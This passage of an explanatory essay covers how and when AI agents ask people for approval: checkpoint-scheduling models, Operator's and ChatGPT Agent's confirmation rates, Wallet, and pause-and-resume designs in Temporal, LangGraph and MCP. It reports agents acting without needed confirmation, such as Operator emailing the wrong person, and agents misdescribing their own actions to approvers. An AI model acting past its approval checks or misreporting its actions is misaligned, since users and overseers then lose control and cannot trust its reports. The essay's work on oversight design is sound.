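- (m − i) × D is the time for diagnosis. The user inspects one step after another, at D each, until they reach the wrong one.
- F is the time the user takes to explain the fix.
- (j − m + 1) × R is the time the agent takes to redo the wrong step and all the steps after it, at R each.
- V(m − 1) is the expected time from the last correct step onward. The model needs this because the redone steps also have to pass a check and may go wrong again.

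V(i) is the smallest value of T(i, k) among all possible next checkpoints k, and it is zero once the user has confirmed the last step. The computer can therefore start at the end of the task and work backward, finding the best next checkpoint for each position. The formula omits the time the agent takes to do each step the first time, because it is the same for every schedule. F doesn't affect where the checkpoints go either, because someone has to explain each fix whether they find the error early or late.

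Horvitz's 1999 analysis of when an assistant should ask a question covered a single decision. This model adds that later steps depend on earlier ones, so finding an error late means redoing more work.

### A two-step example

Suppose a task has two steps, each right 80% of the time, and C, D and R are each 1. This example ignores F.

If the user checks after each step, every step costs one confirmation plus a 20% chance of one diagnosis, one redo and another round. Call the total x:

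x = 1 + 0.2 × (1 + 1 + x), so x = 1.75

Two steps cost 3.5.

If the user checks only at the end, the first step is wrong 20% of the time. The user then inspects one step, the agent redoes both and the process starts over. In another 16% of cases (0.8 × 0.2), the first step is right and the second is wrong. The user inspects two steps, the agent redoes one, and that last step still has an expected cost of 1.75. Call the total y:

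y = 1 + 0.2 × (1 + 2 + y) + 0.16 × (2 + 1 + 1.75), so y = 2.95

Checking once is cheaper. The order reverses if each step is right only half the time:

| Chance that a step is right | Check only at the end | Check after each step |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.95 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 8.5 | 8 |

The two schedules are equally good when each step is right about 62% of the time. These figures assume that the user keeps to one schedule even after finding an error. In the full model, the user can switch to the better schedule at that point, which slightly lowers the worse figure in each row (to 3.39 and 8.25) but doesn't change which schedule is better.

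### Forty-eight people try both

Zhou and colleagues then compared the model's checkpoints with a single check at the end. Their 48 participants supervised simulated agents in three tasks: shopping, image editing and Overcooked. The researchers fixed how long each agent took and where it went wrong, basing the mistakes on real ones. In the shopping task, for example, the agent failed to replace an item that was out of stock.

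The checkpoints were placed on the assumption that an agent gets each step right 87.5% of the time in the 8-step shopping task, 91% in the 12-step image editing task and 93% in the 16-step Overcooked task. At those rates, an agent would finish each task without an error only about a third of the time.

The tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the model's checkpoints and 265 seconds with a check at the end, a saving of 13.54%. The saving was 17% in shopping, 16% in Overcooked and 7% in image editing. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the checkpoints, seven preferred a single check at the end, and two had no preference.

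The saving depended heavily on where the error was. The last column below shows how often the first error would fall in the early, middle and late parts of a 12-step task, with four steps in each part and each step 91% reliable.

| Position of the error | Effect of checkpoints on total time | Expected frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Early | About 29% less | 31% |
| Middle | About 2% less | 22% |
| Late | 4.5% more | 15% |
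| No error | Not reported | 32% |

Checking an AI agent part way through a task saves the most work when the agent makes an error early, because an early error spoils more of the work than a late one. If the error comes late, the earlier checks find nothing and only add time.

The last row matters because the researchers compared only trials that contained an error. Each participant also had one trial without an error, so that they wouldn't always expect one. At these rates, about a third of runs in ordinary use would have no error, and extra checks would only slow those runs down. But first errors would come early more often than late, which favors checkpoints. The 13.54% could therefore be too high or too low for real agents, even if they made mistakes exactly as often as the model assumes.

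### Whose time the checkpoints save

Nearly all of the 36 seconds saved must have come from the agent repeating fewer steps. Across both conditions, the agent's work took up 78% of the total time, confirmation 13% and diagnosis 9%. Checkpoints cut diagnosis time by 17%, but diagnosis took only about 22 seconds on average, so this saved roughly four seconds. People spent more time on confirmation in total, although each confirmation was 38% quicker because there was less to check.

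That helps someone who sits and waits for the agent, as the participants did. But someone who wants to do other work in the meantime may prefer one interruption at the end, even if the agent takes a little longer. In the two-step example with 50% reliable steps, suppose that returning to the task doubles the time each confirmation takes, from 1 unit to 2. A single check at the end then takes 11.5 units in total and checking after each step takes 12, so the single check is better again. Iqbal and Horvitz's study of email and chat alerts suggests that an interruption can use up much more than double the time it takes to respond.

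In the survey, 77% of participants disagreed that checkpoints had disrupted their flow. But they had nothing else to do during the 15-minute session, so the checkpoints had little to disrupt.

The shopping result may also exaggerate the benefit, because when a participant marked a step as wrong, the simulated agent redid all the steps after it. That makes sense for a trip with the wrong dates, but an agent that forgot a stapler could just add it, without redoing the paper and pens it added to the cart afterward. Checkpoints are most useful when later steps depend on earlier ones, which is rarely the case with a shopping list.

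The model also assumes that users catch every error at a checkpoint. The eight people in the first study missed some errors even though they were looking for them. If users are likely to miss an error at a checkpoint, it saves less time and may give them false confidence that everything before it is right.

Zhou and colleagues tested checking after every step only in a computer simulation, not with participants. Each step in the simulation had a fixed chance of becoming a checkpoint, and they ran each version 5,000 times. Very few or very many checks took longer than a moderate number, and the model's schedule did slightly better than the best random one. But the simulation used the model's own assumptions about how people behave, so it can't test them.

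### More reliable agents and longer tasks

The best schedule for checks depends strongly on how often the agent gets each step right. In Zhou and colleagues' simulation of a 16-step task, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step when steps were at most 70% reliable, but only one check, at the end, when they were 99% reliable. About 15% of runs would still contain an error at 99%, but finding and redoing those runs takes less time than checking every run part way through.

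Zhou and colleagues cite success rates of 30% to 60% on benchmarks of long tasks, but those figures are for models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, which are now several generations old. Agents have improved a great deal since, but users still can't skip the final check. In September 2026, Hale reported in *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks* that agents still had trouble browsing the web on their own.

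When errors are rare, the model comes close to a simple rule. Let e be the chance that a step goes wrong and n the number of steps between checks. Confirmation then costs C / n per step. An error spoils about half the steps since the last check on average, so diagnosing and redoing them costs about e × n × (D + R) / 2 per step. The sum is smallest when

n = √(2C / (e × (D + R)))

For image editing, the researchers' simulation used 10 seconds to confirm, 3 to diagnose a step and 10 to redo one. With those times, the rule gives:

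| Errors per step | Best gap between checks | Chance that 100 steps contain no error |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 4 steps | Below 0.01% |
| 1% | 12 steps | 37% |
| 0.1% | 39 steps | 90% |
| 0.01% | 124 steps | 99% |

Because of the square root, an agent that makes a hundredth as many errors can go only ten times as long between checks. This matters because people give better agents longer tasks. An agent whose steps are 99% reliable has about a 90% chance of completing a 10-step task without an error, and an agent whose steps are 99.9% reliable has about the same chance on a 100-step task. The first agent needs only a check at the end, but the second should have two or three checks, because a mistake near the start of a long task wastes much more work.

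An agent's reliability can also vary between steps of a task. In another simulation, Zhou and colleagues set four middle steps to be 75% reliable and the others 90% or 95%. The model concentrated its checks around the weak steps. An agent that is good at searching but often selects the wrong date could therefore ask the user to check its work just after it selects a date.

Scheduling the checks would require an estimate of the agent's error rates, which depend on the website and the user. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting with an estimate from benchmarks and updating it after each confirmed step. If the starting estimate is equivalent to nine successes and one failure, the agent's estimated reliability is 90%. After 20 more correct steps, it rises to 29 out of 30, or about 97%, and the checks become less frequent. One participant compared this to a new employee, who shows a manager intermediate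 work at first and only the finished product later.

Users don't always judge an agent's reliability well. Some participants thought shopping was too trivial to need many checks, but agents often failed at it. The model scheduled more checks than these people expected, which could annoy them even if the extra checks saved time.

The model accounts only for time, which is a serious gap when an action can't be undone. With a very reliable agent, the model would schedule one check after the last step. If that step is paying for the hotel, the check comes too late. Zhou and colleagues propose that future versions also account for money and risk, and require checks before high-stakes actions.

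### Confirmation before paying or sending

Browser agents already ask for approval part way through a task. In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used websites by looking at screenshots and clicking. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that the agent made 13 harmful errors when the company ran it on 100 typical tasks without safeguards. Users could have reversed eight within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong person, a wrong food order and a reminder to take medication on the wrong date.

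OpenAI trained Operator to ask for the user's confirmation before completing a purchase, sending an email or taking other actions with outside effects. In a test of 607 tasks, it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI estimates that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%.

That estimate is so close to the 92% that it may assume users notice every mistake they are asked about, which they probably don't. In Yan's study of a simulated assistant, people blocked about 60% of the everyday actions that went too far. If Operator asked about 92% of the five serious errors in every 100 tasks and users caught 60% of those, more than two errors would remain, compared with fewer than one if users caught all those they were asked about. Users may spot a wrong recipient more easily than an unrequested action, so the number of remaining errors could be lower.

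OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that Operator's successor, released that July, asked for confirmation in 91% of the relevant cases overall, which OpenAI considers an underestimate. It asked in 100% of financial transactions and 99.9% of high-stakes messages. Being stricter in these cases is sensible, because one missed confirmation for a bank payment can do more harm than many missed ones for calendar entries.

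A confirmation at checkout prevents a bad purchase but not the wasted work before it. If the user notices the wrong dates only when the agent is ready to pay, the agent has to choose the hotel again. Checking the dates earlier would have avoided this, so a long booking may need both kinds of check.

OpenAI also gave both agents a "watch mode" for sensitive sites such as email. The agent paused whenever the user became inactive or left the page. This made it more likely that someone was there to notice a mistake, but it removed much of the reason to delegate the task, since the user couldn't do anything else while the agent worked.

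Operator handed control back to the user when it got stuck or needed a password. Futurism quotes an early user on Reddit who found it "simply too slow" and was annoyed that it didn't ask for help when it clearly needed to. One user's experience is weak evidence, but it shows that people can want an agent to interrupt them less and still want it to ask more often about the right things.

### Asking for help only when stuck

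*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that Microsoft researchers built to study when an agent should ask the user. The agent browses the web, writes code and handles files. Its developers sorted its actions by whether the user could undo them. The agent may always scroll a page without permission, but it must ask before it uploads a file. Clicking a button could do almost anything, so a separate AI model decides whether each click needs approval.

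Magentic-UI can also ask the user for help, but it is instructed to try everything else first. The researchers tested this on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web research and work with files. Another AI model acted as the user.

| Arrangement | Questions answered correctly | Share of tasks in which the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 30.3% | None |
| With a simulated user running a stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% |
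| With a simulated user who had a written plan for each question | 51.9% | 10% |

The agent's questions, asked in 10% of tasks, can account for at most 10 of the 21.6 percentage points gained in the last row. The simulated user also commented on the plan before the agent started, and supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, when the agent had none. Despite the researchers' precautions, it also gave the answer away in some of the other tasks. The experiment shows that a well-informed user can help a weak agent considerably, but it doesn't show that an occasional question is enough. A real user might do better, because people can also step in without being asked.

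The agent's running time could help decide when to ask a person to check its work. On another benchmark, which uses tasks on live websites, the median successful run took 114 seconds and the median failed run took 237. A run that lasts much longer than usual may therefore be worth checking, although some runs are long because the task is hard, and the agent will still complete it.

Mozannar and colleagues also had 12 people use Magentic-UI to order a pizza, collect tuna recipes and compare aquarium ticket prices at the same time. Six thought the agent didn't need approval to add an item to a cart. Several wanted it to ask before making payments, and some before sending emails or subscribing to a service. Three found it excessive that the agent asked them to approve a new plan after they had asked for the change, much like the Vista user who complained about having to confirm what he had just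 told the computer to do.

Five participants wanted the agent to ask more questions when a request was vague. One said that an agent searching for restaurants could ask about the user's budget and whether they were vegan. Two preferred to answer several questions at once. Such questions are probably most useful before the work starts, for the same reason that Zhou and colleagues' checkpoints saved the most time when the error was early. Approving a plan serves a similar purpose.

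Four people wanted to change a step the agent had already completed and rerun the task from there. That is the correct-and-redo part of Zhou and colleagues' pattern, and it works only if the system has saved its state at that step.

Participants didn't always correct the errors they noticed. One saw that the agent had found only five of six recipes and accepted that as good enough. Another realized that the aquarium prices came from an unofficial site and trusted them anyway. These two cases suggest that a check at the end can fail even when the user sees the problem. By then, accepting a slightly wrong result is easier than sending the agent back to fix it. However, people may care less about an error in a study than in their own family's budget.

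Eight of the 12 people complained about delays. Several said they would rather let the agent work in the background, and one said that watching it the whole time "defeats the whole purpose". Some felt comfortable leaving it alone because they knew it would ask before doing anything important. Others found it hard to work out what had happened while they were away.

### Purchases by always-on agents

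OpenAI's newer agents, called dots, are always on, so watching them constantly is impractical. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that users set goals and define what dots may do on their own. A separate check also runs before a dot acts.

Purchases still need a person's approval. In November 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which it built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that the user reviews the items, total and card before each purchase, then approves it with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. The payment network issues a substitute card number for the agent to use only after the user approves.

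This is a stronger safeguard than Operator's confirmations in one respect. A dot that pays through Wallet has no card number until the user approves, so it can't skip the approval, whereas Operator asked because OpenAI had trained it to and sometimes failed to ask. But a fingerprint shows only who approved the purchase, not whether they read the list of items, and people may come to approve purchases as automatically as they unlock their phones.

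The user may also have to check again after approving an action. OpenAI (2026) warns in its release notes that approval alone doesn't confirm an order and tells users to look for the merchant's confirmation. Some websites block agents, and fraud systems may reject their purchases, so an order can fail after the user has approved it and stopped paying attention.

The companies expect to ask for approval less often over time. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Visa expected people to approve most agents' purchases individually at first. Constantin reports that OpenAI expects users to eventually hand over purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. Limits would remove most of the interruptions, but in Yan's study, people who set rules in advance blocked fewer excessive actions than people who reviewed each action. A spending limit caps what a bad purchase can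 cost, but it wouldn't stop an agent from booking a cheap hotel for the wrong week.

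## Agents that pause for approval and resume later

An always-on agent may be ready to pay for something at three in the morning, when the person who has to approve it is asleep. The delay may only postpone the payment, or it may also cause the agent to lose the work it has already done, depending on how the program waits.

### What happens when a program blocks

Suppose an agent prepares a company's monthly invoices and needs permission to send them. In the simplest design, it displays a request for approval and stops at that point in its code.

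1. The process (the running copy of the program) stays open. Its memory holds the agent's place in the task, the totals it has calculated and its logins to other services.
2. Nobody answers. The process does no work, but it still takes up memory and perhaps a rented machine.
3. A timeout passes. The program may set one itself, or a cloud service may limit how long a job can run. A laptop that restarts for an update has the same effect.
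4. The process ends, and everything that existed only in its memory disappears.
5. The person comes back, finds that the task has failed and starts it again.

Any changes the first run made are still in place when the second run starts. If the first run created draft invoices in the accounting system, the agent may create them again. An AI agent also may not repeat its steps exactly. It might group the charges differently the second time, so the person can't safely reuse a decision they made about the first run.

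Blocking is a reasonable design when someone is sitting at the screen. A ten-second wait for a click rarely causes a timeout, and the code is simpler to write. Blocking becomes a problem when people leave the program to run by itself.

### Saving the state

In the asynchronous version, the program stores its progress, sends the question and stops running until the answer arrives. The software company Temporal makes a system for running programs this way. Its *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to delete all test data from a live database.

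1. An AI model reads the request and proposes an action. If the action isn't risky, the program carries it out immediately.
2. If the action is risky, the program gives the request an identifier and notifies a person, for example by email or Slack.
3. The program waits. Temporal keeps its saved state, so the wait can last for hours or days without using any computing power.
4. The person's decision arrives as a "signal", a message addressed to that run of the program and labeled with the request's identifier.
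5. The program checks that the identifier matches the request it is waiting on. It then carries out the action or cancels it.

Temporal also stores the timer that limits the wait, so a crash doesn't reset it. To resume, Temporal reruns the program's code, taking the results of completed actions from a log instead of performing them again.

A program can't save everything when it pauses. For example, a login to another website may expire during the wait, and the agent then has to sign in again before continuing.

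### A four-hour wait

Suppose a task has six steps of ten minutes each and needs approval before step 3. The agent starts at 0:00 and asks for approval at 0:20. The approver has gone out and answers four hours later, at 4:20.

| Design | What happens | Agent's working time | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block, with a 30-minute timeout | The process ends at 0:50. The person restarts it at 4:20 and approves at 4:40. | 80 minutes | 5:20 |
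| Save the state | The agent resumes at step 3 at 4:20. | 60 minutes | 5:00 |
| Save the state and keep working | The agent does steps 5 and 6 during the wait, then steps 3 and 4 after the answer. | 60 minutes | 4:40 |
| Ask at the start | The person approves at 0:00, before going out. | 60 minutes | 1:00 |

Saving the state gains only 20 minutes over blocking, because it avoids repeating steps 1 and 2 but doesn't shorten the four-hour wait. The gain is larger if the question comes later. If approval were needed before step 6, restarting would repeat 50 minutes of work and finish at 5:50, while resuming from the saved state would finish at 5:00. If the person answered within half an hour, the two designs would finish at the same time. A blocked process with no timeout would also finish at 5:00 if nothing interrupted it during the four hours.

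Saving the state also takes less of the person's attention. They answer once at 4:20 and can leave again. With blocking, they have to restart the task and be available 20 minutes later, when the agent reaches the same question. If they go into a meeting at 4:30, the second request may time out too.

If an agent works on steps 5 and 6 while it waits for approval of step 3, this helps only if those steps don't depend on step 3. There is also a small risk of wasted work, because a person who refuses step 3 may abandon the whole task.

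Asking while the person is still there saves the most by far, but they then have to decide without seeing what steps 1 and 2 produce. They can approve emailing customers about the recall, but if step 2 draws up the list, they can't yet check that it has the right customers. They could instead approve within limits, such as up to 50 emails to people who bought the product this year. The agent would then ask again only if the list broke those limits.

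Asynchronous approval therefore saves work and attention but doesn't make anyone answer sooner. It might even make them answer later, because a message in a queue is easier to ignore than a dialog box that blocks the screen. The arithmetic above doesn't account for this, since it uses the same four-hour delay for every design that asks after the person has gone.

Temporal's documentation describes how its software behaves, but not whether users benefit. Researchers could test that by randomly assigning people doing the same work to one design or the other, then comparing finishing times, restarts and catch rates. Iqbal and Horvitz's study of office workers indirectly supports letting people choose when to answer, since those who responded to an alert immediately often rushed to finish a paragraph first, but the study did not include a queue of approvals.

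### Code that runs twice

Resuming a paused program can cause mistakes that a yes-or-no box doesn't. LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, describes several in its documentation for LangGraph. A LangGraph program consists of steps called nodes. When the code in a node calls the `interrupt` function, LangGraph saves the program's state and waits indefinitely for an answer.

Each saved state has a label, called a thread ID, which the developer must supply along with the answer. A new label starts an empty run, so using the wrong one has much the same result as losing the state. The developer must also store the state somewhere durable, such as a database, because a crash will erase it if it is only in the machine's memory.

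After a person answers, LangGraph runs the whole node again from the beginning instead of resuming at the line where it stopped. When it reaches the question again, it uses the person's answer instead of asking. Suppose a node creates an invoice in the accounting system, asks whether to send it, and then sends it. The step that creates the invoice runs once before the pause and again after it, so the customer's account now has two invoices. If the node asked two questions in a row, there would be three.

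The simplest remedy is to ask for approval before creating the invoice, or to create it in a separate node that finishes before the approval request. Another is to make the action idempotent. For example, the code could check for invoice 1042 and create it only if it doesn't exist. This also helps when a node creates the invoice but crashes before LangGraph records that the node has finished, since a retry would otherwise create a second invoice.

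Answers can also be matched to the wrong question. Within a node, LangGraph matches answers to questions by their order. Suppose the node asks "Send the invoice?" and then "Delete the customer's old records?", and the person says yes to the first. If something changes and the code skips the first question when it runs again, LangGraph will use that "yes" for the deletion. LangChain tells developers to keep the questions in the same order and never skip one conditionally. Temporal's example is safer in this respect because each decision includes the identifier of the request it answers.

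Invalid answers cause a smaller problem. If a node keeps asking until it gets a valid date, each new attempt replays all the earlier ones. LangChain advises developers to ask once per run of the node and run the node again if the answer is invalid.

### Old approvals and late answers

The facts behind a person's approval may change before the agent acts on it. A hotel room that cost $180 at noon may cost $240 at 4 p.m. LangChain recommends that agents check prices, stock levels and policies again after a long pause, before acting on them.

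The agent then needs a rule for what to do if something has changed. If it asks again after every change, it could keep asking forever, because the price may move again while the person is deciding. It would be better to ask the person to approve a range, such as "Book this room if it costs no more than $200", so that the approval stays valid while the price is within that range. The approval could also have an expiry date, since someone who agreed to a trip on Monday may have made other plans by Thursday.

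Code review has a similar problem when a pull request no longer fits the main copy of the code. The software usually detects that conflict, but a booking agent has no automatic way to detect that its user has changed their mind.

A person may also answer after the timeout. In Temporal's example, a request expires after five minutes unless the developer changes the setting, and the run then ends without carrying out the action. Someone who approves it in the sixth minute may believe they have authorized the action. The system should show that the request has expired and offer to restart the task.

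It would be worse if the late answer took effect. Suppose the agent has restarted and now wants to delete a different set of files. Without an identifier, a "yes" meant for the first set could authorize deleting the second. An identifier prevents this because the program ignores any answer that doesn't match an open request.

Some companies keep approvals in a separate system, such as the one their finance department uses for payments. In that case, LangChain recommends that the agent submit the payment request, save its reference number and pause. When the agent resumes, it should use that number to look up the request's status, because the person who resumed it has not necessarily approved the payment. If the finance department hasn't decided, the agent should go back to waiting rather than submit a second request.

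### When nobody answers

Every approval step with a timeout needs a default for when nobody responds. Temporal's example treats no response as a refusal, and its documentation mentions escalating to someone else as a possible extension. A system can also proceed with the action, which gives the person a veto instead of requiring their approval, like level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

| Default | Suitable when | Main danger |
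|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The action is hard to undo and waiting does little harm, as with deleting old data | Useful work stops because someone was at lunch |
| Proceed | A mistake is easy to undo, or delay is worse than a mistake | Nobody may have seen the request |
| Escalate | Both delay and a mistake would be expensive | The next person may know less about the task, or may not answer either |

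Horvitz's threshold from the first section can help choose between refusing and proceeding when a request goes unanswered. Claude Code's users approved 97% of the prompts they saw. If an unanswered request has the same chance of being one the user wants, proceeding is better unless an unwanted action would do more than about 32 times as much harm as a wanted one would do good. Filing an email in the wrong folder is well within that limit, but deleting a live database is far outside it. The 97% figure probably overstates how often users want the action, though, because many approve prompts without reading them.

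Escalation requires an accurate record of who is responsible for what. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) describes an Anthropic employee whose name was on an old document about company merchandise. Agents kept sending that employee requests for T-shirts and mugs long after the employee's responsibilities had changed. Those requests were harmless, but a request to approve a database change could also go to the wrong person and lapse without the right person seeing it.

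An agent can wait indefinitely for approval, as LangGraph does unless the developer adds a limit. This avoids choosing a default and suits tasks with no deadline, but if an agent waits three weeks for permission to book a flight, the flight may leave before anyone approves the booking.

### Sending the question to a phone

People may answer sooner if the question reaches them wherever they are, such as on their phone. The program then needs a way to match the answer to the task waiting for it.

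One method is a callback token, a hard-to-guess code that the system sends with the approval request. The task stays paused until someone returns the code with a decision. Amazon's Step Functions service uses these tokens and can keep a task waiting for up to a year. If the token is in an emailed link, anyone who is forwarded the email may be able to approve the action, so the linked page should also check who is answering.

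CIBA (Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication), a standard that the OpenID Foundation published in 2021, includes that check. For example, a travel company's program might need permission to use a customer's bank account. It sends the bank's authorization server a request identifying the customer, and the server returns a request number and an expiry time. The server then asks the customer to approve the request on their own phone. The phone and the travel company's screen can show the same short code, so the customer knows which request they are answering.

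Meanwhile, the travel company's program either checks with the server at intervals or waits for a message from it. If the customer approves, the program gets an access token, a digital key that lets it use the account within set limits. If the request expires first, the program gets an error. It has no token until the customer approves, so it can't skip the approval step by mistake. ChatGPT Wallet's substitute card numbers provide a similar safeguard.

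Vendors now sell tools for approving requests by phone from AI agents in general. Fortin's article appears on the blog of one such vendor, Kin, whose product collects requests from different agents in a single list. Users can answer on a phone or watch and add a note as an instruction to the agent. Fortin points out that without such a list, one question may be waiting in a terminal, another in a browser tab and a third in an editor that the user closed an hour ago. An agent could wait all day if nobody finds its question.

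A small screen makes it easier to answer an approval request but harder to check what is being approved. A watch can show the question "Merge this change?" but has hardly any room for the change itself. Fortin advises having agents present two or three options with the consequences of each, along with a recommendation, so that the user can decide in seconds. That suits a choice about timing, such as whether to wait for a colleague's review. For a safety decision, the user has to rely on the agent's description of what it is about to do, and Zhou and colleagues' study found that such descriptions were sometimes wrong.

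Kin also batches requests when an app sends more than ten in a minute. It holds the rest, and the user settles them all with one answer. This would have suited Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout, which were sending nearly the same request at every dark traffic light. Batching is riskier when one answer covers 40 unrelated actions.

Other people answer less often. Fortin cites a developer who reads all of his agents' blocked requests between 8:00 and 8:30 each morning. If requests arrive evenly around the clock, each waits about 12 hours on average. That may be fine for one question, but a task with three questions, each depending on the previous answer, would take three mornings. An agent working for someone like this should ask its questions together wherever it can.

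### Questions in the Model Context Protocol

An agent often works through other companies' tools, and a tool may also need input from the user. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to such tools. The application is the client, and the program that offers the tool is the server. Normally, the client sends a request and waits for the server to reply, which is fine for a database query but not for a report that takes an hour to prepare.

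Vaswani (2026), in *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension*, explains how the standard has changed. The November 2025 version introduced tasks as an experiment. The server could reply immediately with a task number, and the client would check on the task periodically. But if the server needed input from the user, the client had to stop checking and hold a connection open while it waited. The proposal to replace this design, on a Model Context Protocol site, called it "a blocking trap" because the connection had to last until the whole operation was complete.

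In the version of July 2026, the server includes its question in an ordinary status reply. The client can show it to the user, close the connection and send the answer separately when it has one. Vaswani summarizes the difference:

| | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that a request becomes a task | The client | The server, if the client supports tasks |
| How the server asks the user a question | Over a connection that blocks | In a normal status reply |
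| How the client gets the result | In a separate request that blocks | In the final status reply |
| What happens on cancellation | The server cancels and reports the task's state | The server acknowledges the request, but the task may still finish |

The last row matters when a user approves an action and then changes their mind. Pressing "Cancel" tells the server to stop, but the server may complete the task anyway. The client should check whether the task stopped before telling the user that it was cancelled.

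Each task also has a lifetime, which is five minutes in Vaswani's demonstration. That would be too short for a user who has gone to lunch. A server that may ask people for approval needs to allow much longer.

The July version uses a simpler exchange for requests that don't become tasks. According to the Model Context Protocol's list of changes, the server replies that it needs more information, and the client later resends the original request with the answers attached. Neither side has to keep a connection open. But the server receives the same request twice, so developers have to take the same care as with LangGraph. A server that charges a card before it requests a delivery address could charge the card again when the address arrives.

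### Always-on agents

OpenAI's dots, introduced on 29 September 2026, rely on this kind of waiting. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reports that each dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud, so it can keep working after the user closes the chat. It asks for approval before sensitive actions. The user can reach it through ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams, and so does not have to return to one particular screen to answer.

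OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a television that drops in price by $300 a few weeks after the user bought it. The dot notices the sale, checks whether the store refunds the difference, and starts a refund request once the user approves. It does nearly all the work before asking, so the user has little to wait for afterward. If they don't answer, they are no worse off than if the dot had never noticed. But stores usually limit the time for such claims, so the refund may no longer be available if the user approves a week late.

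The user never asked for this refund, unlike most of the requests in earlier sections. Someone who gets an unexpected message from a dot has to learn what it found, whether it is right and why it matters, perhaps while doing something else. Silence is also more likely to mean they aren't interested, which is another reason for a dot to treat it as a refusal.

Many more people will now get such requests. At first, dots were available only on OpenAI's more expensive plans, partly so that the company could learn how people used them. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI added them to the cheaper ChatGPT Plus plan on 2 December at no extra cost. It also reports that Plus users in the United States can use Wallet to approve purchases.

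### How long agents wait for people

In a study of Anthropic's own staff, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August, agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. They concluded that human attention had become the bottleneck. Fortune reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person.

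The 80% figure may include nights. Suppose an agent works for two hours during the day and waits for one, so waiting takes up a third of the time. If the employee leaves the session open from 6 p.m. until 9 a.m., waiting rises to 16 of 18 hours, or 89%, even though nobody has responded more slowly during the workday. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the research, the count of agents' working hours leaves out waits of more than 30 minutes. The 80% figure may not follow the same rule, but if it does, nights hardly affect it.

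Approval requests also account for only part of the waiting. An interactive agent waits after finishing each task, when the user may be reading the result, deciding what to do next or taking a break. The 80% therefore can't show how much time Anthropic's staff would save with fewer approval steps.

Replacing the human approver with another agent may still leave plenty of delay. *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting* (Blahunka, 2026) describes a night in which Claude Code agents built 11 features for a developer's iPhone app, one after another, in 14.6 hours, while a manager agent approved their plans. The AI model was working for only 26% of that time. The rest included running tests, building the app and checking it in a simulated phone. After a few changes to the process, the next run produced twice as many features. These figures come from one person's project, and the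 AI agent that analyzed the logs expected about a tenth of the time to be in the wrong category.

Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, notes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026) that the research never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An agent that has saved its state and released its machine uses almost no computing power while it waits. A person with ten waiting agents may be getting more done than a person with one busy agent. The delay matters when a customer or a deadline depends on the answer, but an average over all sessions doesn't distinguish those cases from the rest.

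The burden on employees is easier to see. According to Fortin, the share of their interactive sessions spent managing agents rather than doing the work itself rose from 10% in fall 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. One engineer compared the agents to small children, who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as they would for a cut finger. Hochstein argues that the agents can't judge when a question is worth an interruption because they lack a good picture of what the engineer is doing.

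Agents could at least include the deadline and the effect of missing it in their approval requests. A message such as "Approve by 5 p.m., or the invoices go out tomorrow" lets the person decide whether to stop what they are doing. If the message is only "Approve?", they have to open the request to find out how urgent it is, which already interrupts them.
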